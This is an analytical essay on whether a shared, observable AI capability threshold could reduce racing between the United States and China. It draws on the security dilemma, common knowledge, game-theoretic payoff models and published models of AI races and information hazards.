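# Can a shared, visible capability threshold stabilise AI competition between rival states?

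## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each worries about what the other could do with a decisive lead. Some analysts think the two would race less, and would have less reason to attack each other's AI projects, if both could see how capable the other's best systems were and agreed on where a dangerous level begins. Such a level is a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of AI ability that is supposed to trigger a change such as a halt, an inspection or a new safeguard. A threshold is shared and visible when the rivals define it the same way and each can observe the other crossing it.

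### The argument in steps

The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Each state sees only part of what its rival has. Laboratories hold back their strongest models, and governments hide military and intelligence uses.
2. Each state therefore prepares for the most dangerous rival that it cannot rule out. This is worst-case planning.
3. The preparations (more chips, shorter safety testing, faster military adoption) alarm the rival, which cannot see the motive behind them.
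4. The rival speeds up in turn, and its haste looks to the other state like proof that the fear was justified.
5. Reliable sight of where each side stands would break the loop, because neither would have to prepare for a rival that does not exist.

The loop is a case of the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) described this as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He quotes a 1903 British army memorandum in which W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Nicholson wrote that if only Britain built, it would gain a "defensive advantage", but if only Russia built the same sort of railway, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built,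 Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better or worse off. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build, but, as Jervis points out, he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

AI probably makes the loop tighter. Railways are hard to hide, but AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), so governments are likely to disagree about how it shifts the balance of power. A hidden lead could also compound. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chip-level devices that could enforce or prove limits on AI work, points out that a state with better AI can use it to develop the next generation faster. Planners who cannot rule out that a rival is slightly ahead therefore have to consider that it could soon be far ahead.

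In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, a writer on the long-term effects of technology, argues that no state can be justifiably confident of winning such a race. A government does not know what AI capabilities a rival has developed or stolen, what the rival knows about the government's own systems, or how far to trust its own intelligence agencies. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Even a clear technical lead might not give a state an advantage in war, since new weapons have often performed unexpectedly in combat. He instead proposes "structured transparency", meaning verification that establishes what a weapon system can and cannot do without exposing how it works.

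Uncertainty also restrains governments, a complication in Drexler's case that the five steps leave out. A government that doubts it would win has a reason not to gamble, while one that becomes sure it is losing might take desperate measures, among which Drexler includes nuclear options. Drexler therefore wants to keep some uncertainties and remove others.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a similar condition in its formal model of rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can). Uncertainty about each other's progress pushes the rivals towards early deployment. Reliable monitoring removes that pressure on the leader if it confirms that the other side will be unable to deploy for a long time. The last step of the argument therefore needs the further premise that what the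 rivals see would reassure them.

### Common knowledge

Private knowledge is also not quite enough. Suppose American spies learn exactly how good China's best model is, and Chinese spies learn the same about America's. Each government knows where both stand, but neither knows that the other knows, so each must still allow for a rival that acts out of ignorance. Philosophers call this situation mutual knowledge. Common knowledge is stronger because it also requires that everyone knows that the others know, and so on without end.

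The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this privately and think that nobody else does. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that the others know too.

An announcement of this sort can change what people do even when they already know what is announced. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, some people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each person can see every face except their own. Suppose two diners are messy. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which everyone can already see, and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons that if the other had seen only clean faces, the other would have wiped at the first ring. The other must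 therefore have seen a messy face, which can only be the reasoner's own. Both wipe at the second ring. For rival states, the nearest equivalent to the cook's announcement is a joint inspection, or a test result that both sides publicly accept. Either could change the states' conduct even if their spies had already told them the answer.

Common knowledge in the strict sense has infinitely many levels, and philosophers dispute whether anyone attains it. Governments could hope at most for one of the weaker versions philosophers have developed, such as approximate common knowledge.

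### Assurance and deterrence

Rival states that can see each other might hold back for either of two reasons. One is deterrence, in which the threat of punishment prevents an act. The other is mutual assurance, in which each state is confident that its rival is also holding back.

Jervis illustrates the problem of assurance with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of doubt about the others, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its players lack evidence about each other. Threats suit a different problem, in which a rival would take advantage if it could do so without consequences.

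Deterrence and assurance make each other harder. To deter a rival, a state has to show that it is able and willing to hurt it, but to assure the rival, it has to show that it is not about to. Jervis notes that a state that makes its rival less vulnerable improves the chances of cooperation but gives up some of its power to coerce, while a state that relies on coercion risks convincing its rival that it is aggressive.

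In Jervis's account, inspection works mainly through assurance. It can ease the security dilemma "when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to", because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of dangers ahead. That condition requires both states to prefer mutual restraint to winning. Inspecting data centres would not show whether the United States and China have that preference.

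### Ceiling, parity and tripwire

The term "AI threshold" can mean different things. It may be a ceiling that neither side passes, a level of parity that both sides have visibly reached, or a tripwire that sets off a response when crossed.

Suppose the United States and China name a capability level, and the United States reaches it while China's best system is seven months behind. If the level is a ceiling, American laboratories must now stop. If the aim is parity, the seven-month gap is the problem, and tensions ease when China catches up. If the level is a tripwire, China or both governments together now respond to the American system, with anything from inspections to sabotage.

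Each version also requires different evidence about the rival. A ceiling holds only while each state has continuing evidence that its rival has nothing above the threshold, in secret projects as well as known ones. Parity is easier to show, because a state that wants its rival to believe it has caught up has a strong reason to display its best system. But parity lasts only while the two states keep pace. A tripwire requires detection early enough for a response to matter. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, relies on a tripwire.

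Vagueness does the most harm to a tripwire. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, an essay posted on an online forum, argues that the moment when AI becomes a decisive capability will probably be recognisable only in hindsight. A state that fears permanent subordination cannot wait that long, so it may consider military action, even nuclear action, before its rival reaches that point. It will feel it has to act earlier if the line is less certain.

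The essay recommends a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight, although a sharper line might seem the natural conclusion. There is good reason to hesitate over a sharper line because, while it removes the guesswork, it also lets a government that is falling behind work out how long it has left.

### Capability, danger and intentions

"Visibility" is just as loose a word, because it could mean that rivals know each other's capability, the danger of the technology, or each other's intentions. They can know one of these without knowing the others.

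Knowing a rival's capability may not reveal its intentions. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each had a fair idea of the other's fleet, because warships are hard to hide, but this did not settle what the ships were for. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the Germans knew, as the British tended to forget, that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British navy. After Hitler's rise, by contrast, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed, because neither doubted what the other's weapons were for.

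Something similar is happening with AI. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political security. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find and weaponise software flaws. Their makers advertise these products, so Chen could see what they do, and he took it as a threat. On the American side, Anthropic has described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" and, alongside that judgement, listed ways the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI, including for censorship, repression and hacking. In both cases, each side interpreted the rival's capability according to what it already believed about the rival's intentions.

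Agreement about the danger does not create trust either. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the decision whether to speed up the development of AGI. It concluded that incentives will keep favouring speed until states build ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. States may be starting to gain some of that knowledge. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security-policy centre in Geneva, found that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks of AI while still competing over semiconductors and supply chains. But a government can believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous and conclude that it should develop it before its rivals do. RAND's condition may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

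Intentions are the hardest of these to make visible, partly because they change. Jervis wrote that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not become aggressive later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. It argues that this would be difficult, though perhaps feasible, if adversaries were already very confident that America would gain such an advantage and would want to use it. If they were unsure, which it describes as more realistic, visible restraint could keep them from becoming worried enough to start a preventive war. Even proven good intentions do not show how dangerous the technology is, and two well-meaning governments that both underestimate the danger could each build a system that neither can control.

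### Where the United States and China stand in late 2026

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

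Other estimates differ in size and unit. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that DeepSeek's own technical report rated the model higher than CAISI's tests did. The same month, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had found near parity, with a performance gap of 2.7 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

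The figures probably differ partly because some measure a gap in scores and others measure a delay. Two models can score within a few percent of each other on a test where the last few points take most of a year to gain. National bias does not explain the spread, since the smallest figure comes from an American university.

The gap also depends on the skill. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models performed like closed models released four and five months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. The gap was wider on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best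 American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Yet in July, shortly after its release, Kimi K3 had ranked third in the world on a general index of model intelligence. ABC News reported that it was ninth by mid-September.

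All these figures describe released models, but the leading laboratories hold stronger unreleased ones, and those are the systems a worst-case planner worries about. The two governments also have unequal access to each other's released models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with the safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. A tester in Beijing using the public versions would face those safeguards, and could easily underestimate what the same models can do when Americans run them without them.

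## When seeing a rival's position makes restraint rational

The United States and China could each learn exactly how strong the other's systems are and still race. Whether this knowledge changes their behaviour depends on what each would gain by holding back. A game with two choices shows this. Suppose each state either holds, keeping its systems below an agreed threshold, or races past it. The table gives one state's payoffs, where higher is better. The rival's payoffs are the same.

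| | The rival holds | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, since each government prefers joint restraint to racing alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds, holding yields 4p on average and racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent will race, even though it would prefer that both held. Evidence that raised both governments' estimates to 70 percent would make holding the better choice for both.

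If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a lead would bring lasting military dominance, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. This is more than the 4p from restraint, whatever p is. Each state therefore does better by racing, but if both race, each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, no belief about the rival makes restraint rational, and a government that could see its rival holding back would still race.

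### How quickly a state must detect cheating

Rivals usually face each other more than once. If the prisoner's dilemma repeats, each state can hold until it detects a breach by the other, then race for ever. Suppose detection takes L rounds. A state that cheats earns 5 per round for L rounds and 2 per round after that. If both states keep holding, each earns 4 per round.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one. The first L rounds carry 1 − δ^L of the total weight, and the later rounds carry the remaining δ^L. Cheating therefore yields a weighted average of 5(1 − δ^L) + 2δ^L = 5 − 3δ^L per round, while holding yields 4. Restraint is rational if δ^L is at least 1/3.

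At a discount factor of 0.8, δ^L is 0.41 for four rounds and slightly under the required third for five, so detection must come within four rounds. A more patient state, with a factor of 0.9, would keep to restraint even if detection took ten rounds. A bigger prize shortens the time allowed for detection. If racing alone were worth 10, δ^L would have to be at least 3/4, and at a discount factor of 0.8 detection would have to come within one round.

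Visibility can substitute for trust if each government expects the other to notice a breach in time and respond. This expectation deters cheating, so a spy whom the rival doesn't know about might catch a breach but would not have discouraged it.

Restraint also depends on how much each state values future rounds. If each round brings a 20 percent chance that someone wins outright and ends the game, even a perfectly patient state has an effective discount factor of only 0.8. If both sides know which round will be the last, restraint is no longer rational in any round. Both will race in the last round because there is no later cooperation to lose. Since they will race then anyway, they also have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

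Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive a similar cutoff in a more detailed model. The players are two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed pace, and a firm that gets ahead of safety research exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm keeps new models hidden for a fixed time before release. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace however short this delay is. If the risk is high, they can sustain one at any delay, because a firm that broke away would endanger itself. At intermediate risk, they can sustain one only if the delay is below a cutoff. Even when detection is quick enough to make restraint possible, joint racing remains an equilibrium, meaning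 that neither firm can do better by changing course alone.

How quickly monitoring must detect cheating may change during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continues development from the first day, it needs about 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress came from copying the leader and there is less and less left to copy. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret sprint would take only 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. As this window shrinks, monitoring has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules the agreement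 out from the start.

Monitoring does not have to be very good to deter cheating. Gan's payoffs are 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a sprint that goes unanswered and 1.0 for an open race, so at the outset a 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time is enough. These numbers are illustrative, and the result also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough to gain a decisive advantage. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only that milestone is decisive, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating, and the agreement has much more time.

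### Why a hundred confirmations can fail

So far both governments have known which game they are in. Suppose instead that the two games are equally likely, and that only American scientists can tell which one it is. If they find that it is the assurance game, a computer in Washington automatically sends a message to one in Beijing. Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each government sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

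This is a version of a puzzle that *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) used to show how different "almost common knowledge" can be from common knowledge. The computers send 100 messages on average, so both governments know that joint restraint is best, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of levels, but they still race.

1. If Beijing hears nothing, the game is almost certainly the prisoner's dilemma, so Beijing races.
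2. Suppose Washington sends one message and gets no reply. Either its message went missing or Beijing's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25 percent, because a reply can go missing only if the message arrived. The chance that Beijing holds is therefore at most 49.75 percent. Washington needs two-thirds, so it races.
3. Suppose Beijing receives that message, replies and hears no more. By the same arithmetic, Washington is probably in the position described in step 2, in which it races. So Beijing races too.
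4. The reasoning repeats at every later message, however many there are.

A public announcement would have made joint restraint an equilibrium at once. *Faulty Communication* found that the failure persists when messages are timed more realistically, and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together.

The result is less bleak for diplomacy than it looks, partly because few people would carry such reasoning through a hundred steps, or count on a rival to do so. The reasoning also depends on payoffs that make each state need more than an even chance that the other will hold before it will hold too. If a joint race were so dangerous that a 40 percent chance was enough, Washington could hold after a single unanswered message.

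*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* replaces the back-and-forth messages with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose an inspectorate sends the same finding to both capitals and each copy has a 99 percent chance of arriving. A government that receives its copy can be 99 percent sure that the other has one too, well above the two-thirds it needs with the payoffs used here. One report on an AI threshold, delivered to both sides, may therefore do more to support restraint than a long exchange of private assurances.

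### How a state can show that it prefers restraint

A government may also be unsure of its rival's payoffs. If Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to get 3 or 5 from racing alone, it puts the chance that Washington holds back at one half at most, and so Beijing races. Two states can therefore end up racing even though both prefer joint restraint.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, argues that such states can escape through costly signals of reassurance, which are gestures that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an untrustworthy one would find too risky to fake. His best-known example is Mikhail Gorbachev's series of concessions at the end of the Cold War. The gesture must be large enough that a state planning to cheat would not make it, but if it is too large, even a trustworthy state may not dare to make it for fear of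 leaving itself exposed.

To show that a state is trustworthy, a gesture must also hurt a cheat more than it hurts a trustworthy state. Suppose a gesture would persuade the rival to hold where it would otherwise have raced. A trustworthy state would gain 2, moving from 2 to 4, while a state that means to cheat would gain 3, moving from 2 to 5. If the gesture hurts both equally, the cheat will accept any loss the trustworthy state would. Opening training centres to inspectors hurts a state that plans to race in secret far more than one that plans to hold. If the trustworthy state loses 0.5 by doing so and the cheat loses 3.5, the trustworthy state ends up with 3.5 and the cheat with 1.5. Only the trustworthy state does better than the 2 it would get from a joint race, so only it lets inspectors in. The difference in losses narrows if inspectors also learn military secrets, which both kinds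 of state want to keep.

### Which game is AI?

The RAND model cited earlier, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), allows for either game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, the shared harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

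Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than the shared loss, c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game above. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared loss of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared loss of 3 produces an assurance game. With these payoffs, a country should hold if the chance that its rival holds is at least the gain divided by the shared loss. That minimum chance is again two-thirds when the loss is 3, and it falls to one-tenth when the loss is 20.

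This model makes the strong assumption that the two countries agree on how great the danger is. If Washington rated the danger at 3 and Beijing rated it at 1, Beijing would accelerate whatever it expected Washington to do. Washington would foresee this and accelerate too, even if each country knew the other's capability perfectly.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier in this version if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. As AGI seems closer, those benefits matter less, and the decision depends mainly on the first-mover prize and the shared loss.

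In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the stronger claim that the assumptions used to justify racing also give states reasons not to race. The first assumption is that artificial superintelligence, or ASI (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field), would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care most about survival. If both are true, a rival about to lose the race has good reason to attack first. An AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Even under control, it would give whoever ran it enormous power at home, perhaps enough to end democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

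They illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. In the text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, so their table appears to print these two payoffs the wrong way round. With the payoffs in the text, restraint is rational if the chance that the rival cooperates is at least one-ninth. This is the basis for their claim that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation".

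But the one-ninth figure comes from illustrative payoffs, and another of their examples shows how easily the result changes. They imagine the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Unlike models with graded safety effort, theirs offers each state only two policies. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, so that if it wins there is no catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Four other quantities matter:

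- The **capability gap** is how far one state leads the other.
- The **winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **Uncertainty**, σ, governs how much a lead or a burst of speed improves the odds of winning.
- The **cost of catastrophe**, C, is relative to a safe win, which is worth 1.

For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The formulas in the paper's appendix imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in an assurance game. When C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling σ makes racing less effective and lowers the two limits on C to about 0.8 and 2.2.

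A clear lead can prevent a joint pause. Suppose the cost of catastrophe, C, is 2 and one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. The laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because this roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 percent. If the two states were level, a joint pause would be possible at the same C.

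Two features of the model favour restraint. First, a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning against an equally capable rival that races, so its "pause" resembles slow and careful development more than a halt. Second, someone always wins in the equations, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible at all. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is thin. It consists mainly of open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

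*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, reaches the bleakest conclusion of the four. Two states are already racing towards AGI, and each decides whether to deploy first. With probability π the system is safe and the leader collects its value, V, at a cost of I. Otherwise both states suffer a loss of D. In a winner-takes-all race the payoffs are:

- **leader:** πV − (1 − π)D − I
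- **follower:** −(1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe, D, is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever πV is more than I, however large D is.

Suppose that the system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, that it would be worth 50 and cost 10, and that each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The leader expects to lose 35 and the follower expects to lose 50, so both try to lead. This is the "suicide region", in which states deploy a system they expect to make them worse off. If each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 485 and the follower 500, so leading is still better by 15.

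### The assumption behind the disagreement

The models disagree mainly about whether a state's own restraint reduces the shared danger.

| Model | What one state's restraint does to the shared danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Removes it if the rival also holds, and otherwise does nothing | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game, depending on the shared cost |
| Katzke and Futerman | Avoids a disastrous race if the rival also holds | Assurance game |
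| Roussel and colleagues | Lowers it even if the rival races, because the careful state may still win | From a race to a pause by each state whatever the other does, depending mainly on the cost of catastrophe |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Nothing, because the rival will deploy anyway | Race, however large the catastrophe |

In the suicide-region example, the follower expects to lose 50 because its rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead there is a chance q that if one state waits, the other will too, so that neither gains or loses anything. Waiting then has an expected loss of 50(1 − q), which is no worse than the leader's expected loss of 35 once q reaches 30 percent. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, q would need to be only 3 percent, so a larger disaster now favours restraint even when the states have very little trust in each other.

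Conversely, in the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should also accelerate, however great the shared harm, because its restraint would prevent nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts RAND's model, which describes a choice made before the race begins, with its own, which describes a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, presents the suicide-region argument to policy readers and concludes that "we cannot rely on trust" to stop the race. That follows if the rival is certain to deploy, but not if there is even a modest chance that it would wait.

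Restraint can even seem to increase the danger. If a state believes that its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, it will expect catastrophe to be more likely if the rival goes first. In the example, its incentive to lead rises from 15 to 25 if a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, and to 115 if it counts as a loss of 1,000. The incentive to hurry is therefore strongest for a government that fears AI and also thinks its rival is careless.

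Restraint also depends on what states want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Pausing while the rival races always lowers that figure, so each state cuts safety to the minimum. The measure leaves out catastrophe, on the reasoning that defeat is an immediate risk and loss of control a later one. A government that thinks this way will not hold back to avoid a danger it shares with its rival.

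It is hard to say which of these assumptions fits the United States and China. Neither has committed to deploying a dangerous system regardless of what the other does, so treating the rival's deployment as certain seems too strong for now. That assumption becomes more plausible late in a race, when a government may have only weeks to respond. Visibility can help by showing that a rival is holding back, but it can also show the opposite.

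*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts both effects at different stages of the same race. Monitoring reassures the leader only while its rival is far from being able to deploy. Near the end, the laggard can see from the same monitoring that it is about to lose, and it may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the gains. If the two states split the value of a safe system equally, neither has a reason to go first.

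## Models of what happens when rivals learn each other's capability

Governments and laboratories usually decide how much testing and security to give up for speed, and rarely choose between stopping and racing as fast as they can. Economists and political scientists have modelled that decision under different assumptions about what rivals know about each other. In several of these models, better information makes both sides less careful, which casts doubt on the idea that visibility calms a race.

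### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, there is a 10 percent chance that its AI causes a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team also has a level of enmity towards its rivals, ranging from 0, where it does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

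The model has three information conditions. Working through it for two teams with maximum enmity, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 2, gives these results:

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both | Leader: the size of its lead, up to 1. Laggard: 0 | 42% |

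A team that does not know even its own capability cannot tell whether reducing safety would win it the race, and with these numbers the risk is not worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, because a weak team expects to be behind. When both capabilities are public, the laggard gives up all safety to catch up, and the leader keeps only as much safety as it can while staying ahead.

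Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk is 10 percent. If both capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of no more than 0.2 without falling behind, and the risk rises to 80 percent. With capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4, publication lowers the risk from 20 percent to zero, because the leader knows it can be completely safe and still be ahead.

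Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, which they call surprising. Governments know something about their own capability, so the relevant comparison for policy is between private and public information, and public information can be the less dangerous of the two. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 0.8 and enmity were 0.8, the same model would give a risk of 70 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium on superintelligence and assume that both states know the gap between them. Based on the earlier result, they conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain.

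### Decisiveness

In *Racing to the Precipice* the better performer always wins, however small its lead. Research is less predictable than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add luck. Their two states have the following characteristics:

- **Capability**, x, reflects resources such as national income and military spending. It lies between 0 and an upper limit, μ.
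- **Safety**, s, is each state's choice, from 0 to 1.
- **Performance** is x − s.
- **Enmity**, η, runs from just above 0 to 1.

If state 1 leads state 2 in performance by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)). The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 percent of the time when m = 1 and about 99 percent of the time when m = 10.

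The winner then puts the technology to use. This succeeds with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. If P is state 1's chance of winning, its expected payoff is:

P × s₁ + (1 − P) × (1 − η) × s₂

Greater decisiveness, m, can reduce safety when two states know they are equally capable. Suppose one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It wins half the time, so the cut loses it ε/2 of safety on average. The cut also raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs when both have safety level s. The expected gain and loss balance at s = 2/(ηm). With maximum enmity (η = 1), both states are fully safe if m is 2 or less, but choose a safety level of 0.5 if m is 4 and 0.2 if m is 10.

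The two states' cuts to safety cancel out, so each still wins half the time. At m = 10, each expects a payoff of 0.1, instead of the 0.5 it would expect if both stayed fully safe.

Solving the same equations for states that are not level, again with maximum enmity and public capabilities, gives these risks of disaster:

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 80% |
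| 0.5 | 8% | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% |

In the more decisive races, a wide gap is much safer than a narrow one. At m = 2, parity is harmless, but a gap adds a little risk because the laggard cuts corners on safety while the leader takes full precautions.

Public information about capability can ease a race by revealing a wide gap or intensify it by revealing near parity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive, with little role for luck. As luck grows more important, states that know they are close soon stop cutting corners, because doing so no longer improves their chances much. States that cannot see each other's capability adjust more slowly, and weak ones go on taking risks against a rival they imagine to be ahead.

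In the main example, where capability ranges up to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information becomes the riskier condition at m = 6. At that level, a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. The harm from publicity does not keep growing beyond that point. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the formulas give a risk of about 49 percent under either condition. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of the model written about AI, compares the same three information conditions.

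Other features of a race can matter as much as information. Enmity, for example, lowers safety in all three conditions. Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give its owner a large advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that even bitter rivals would not take great risks over a new fighter jet, since losing would do them little harm.

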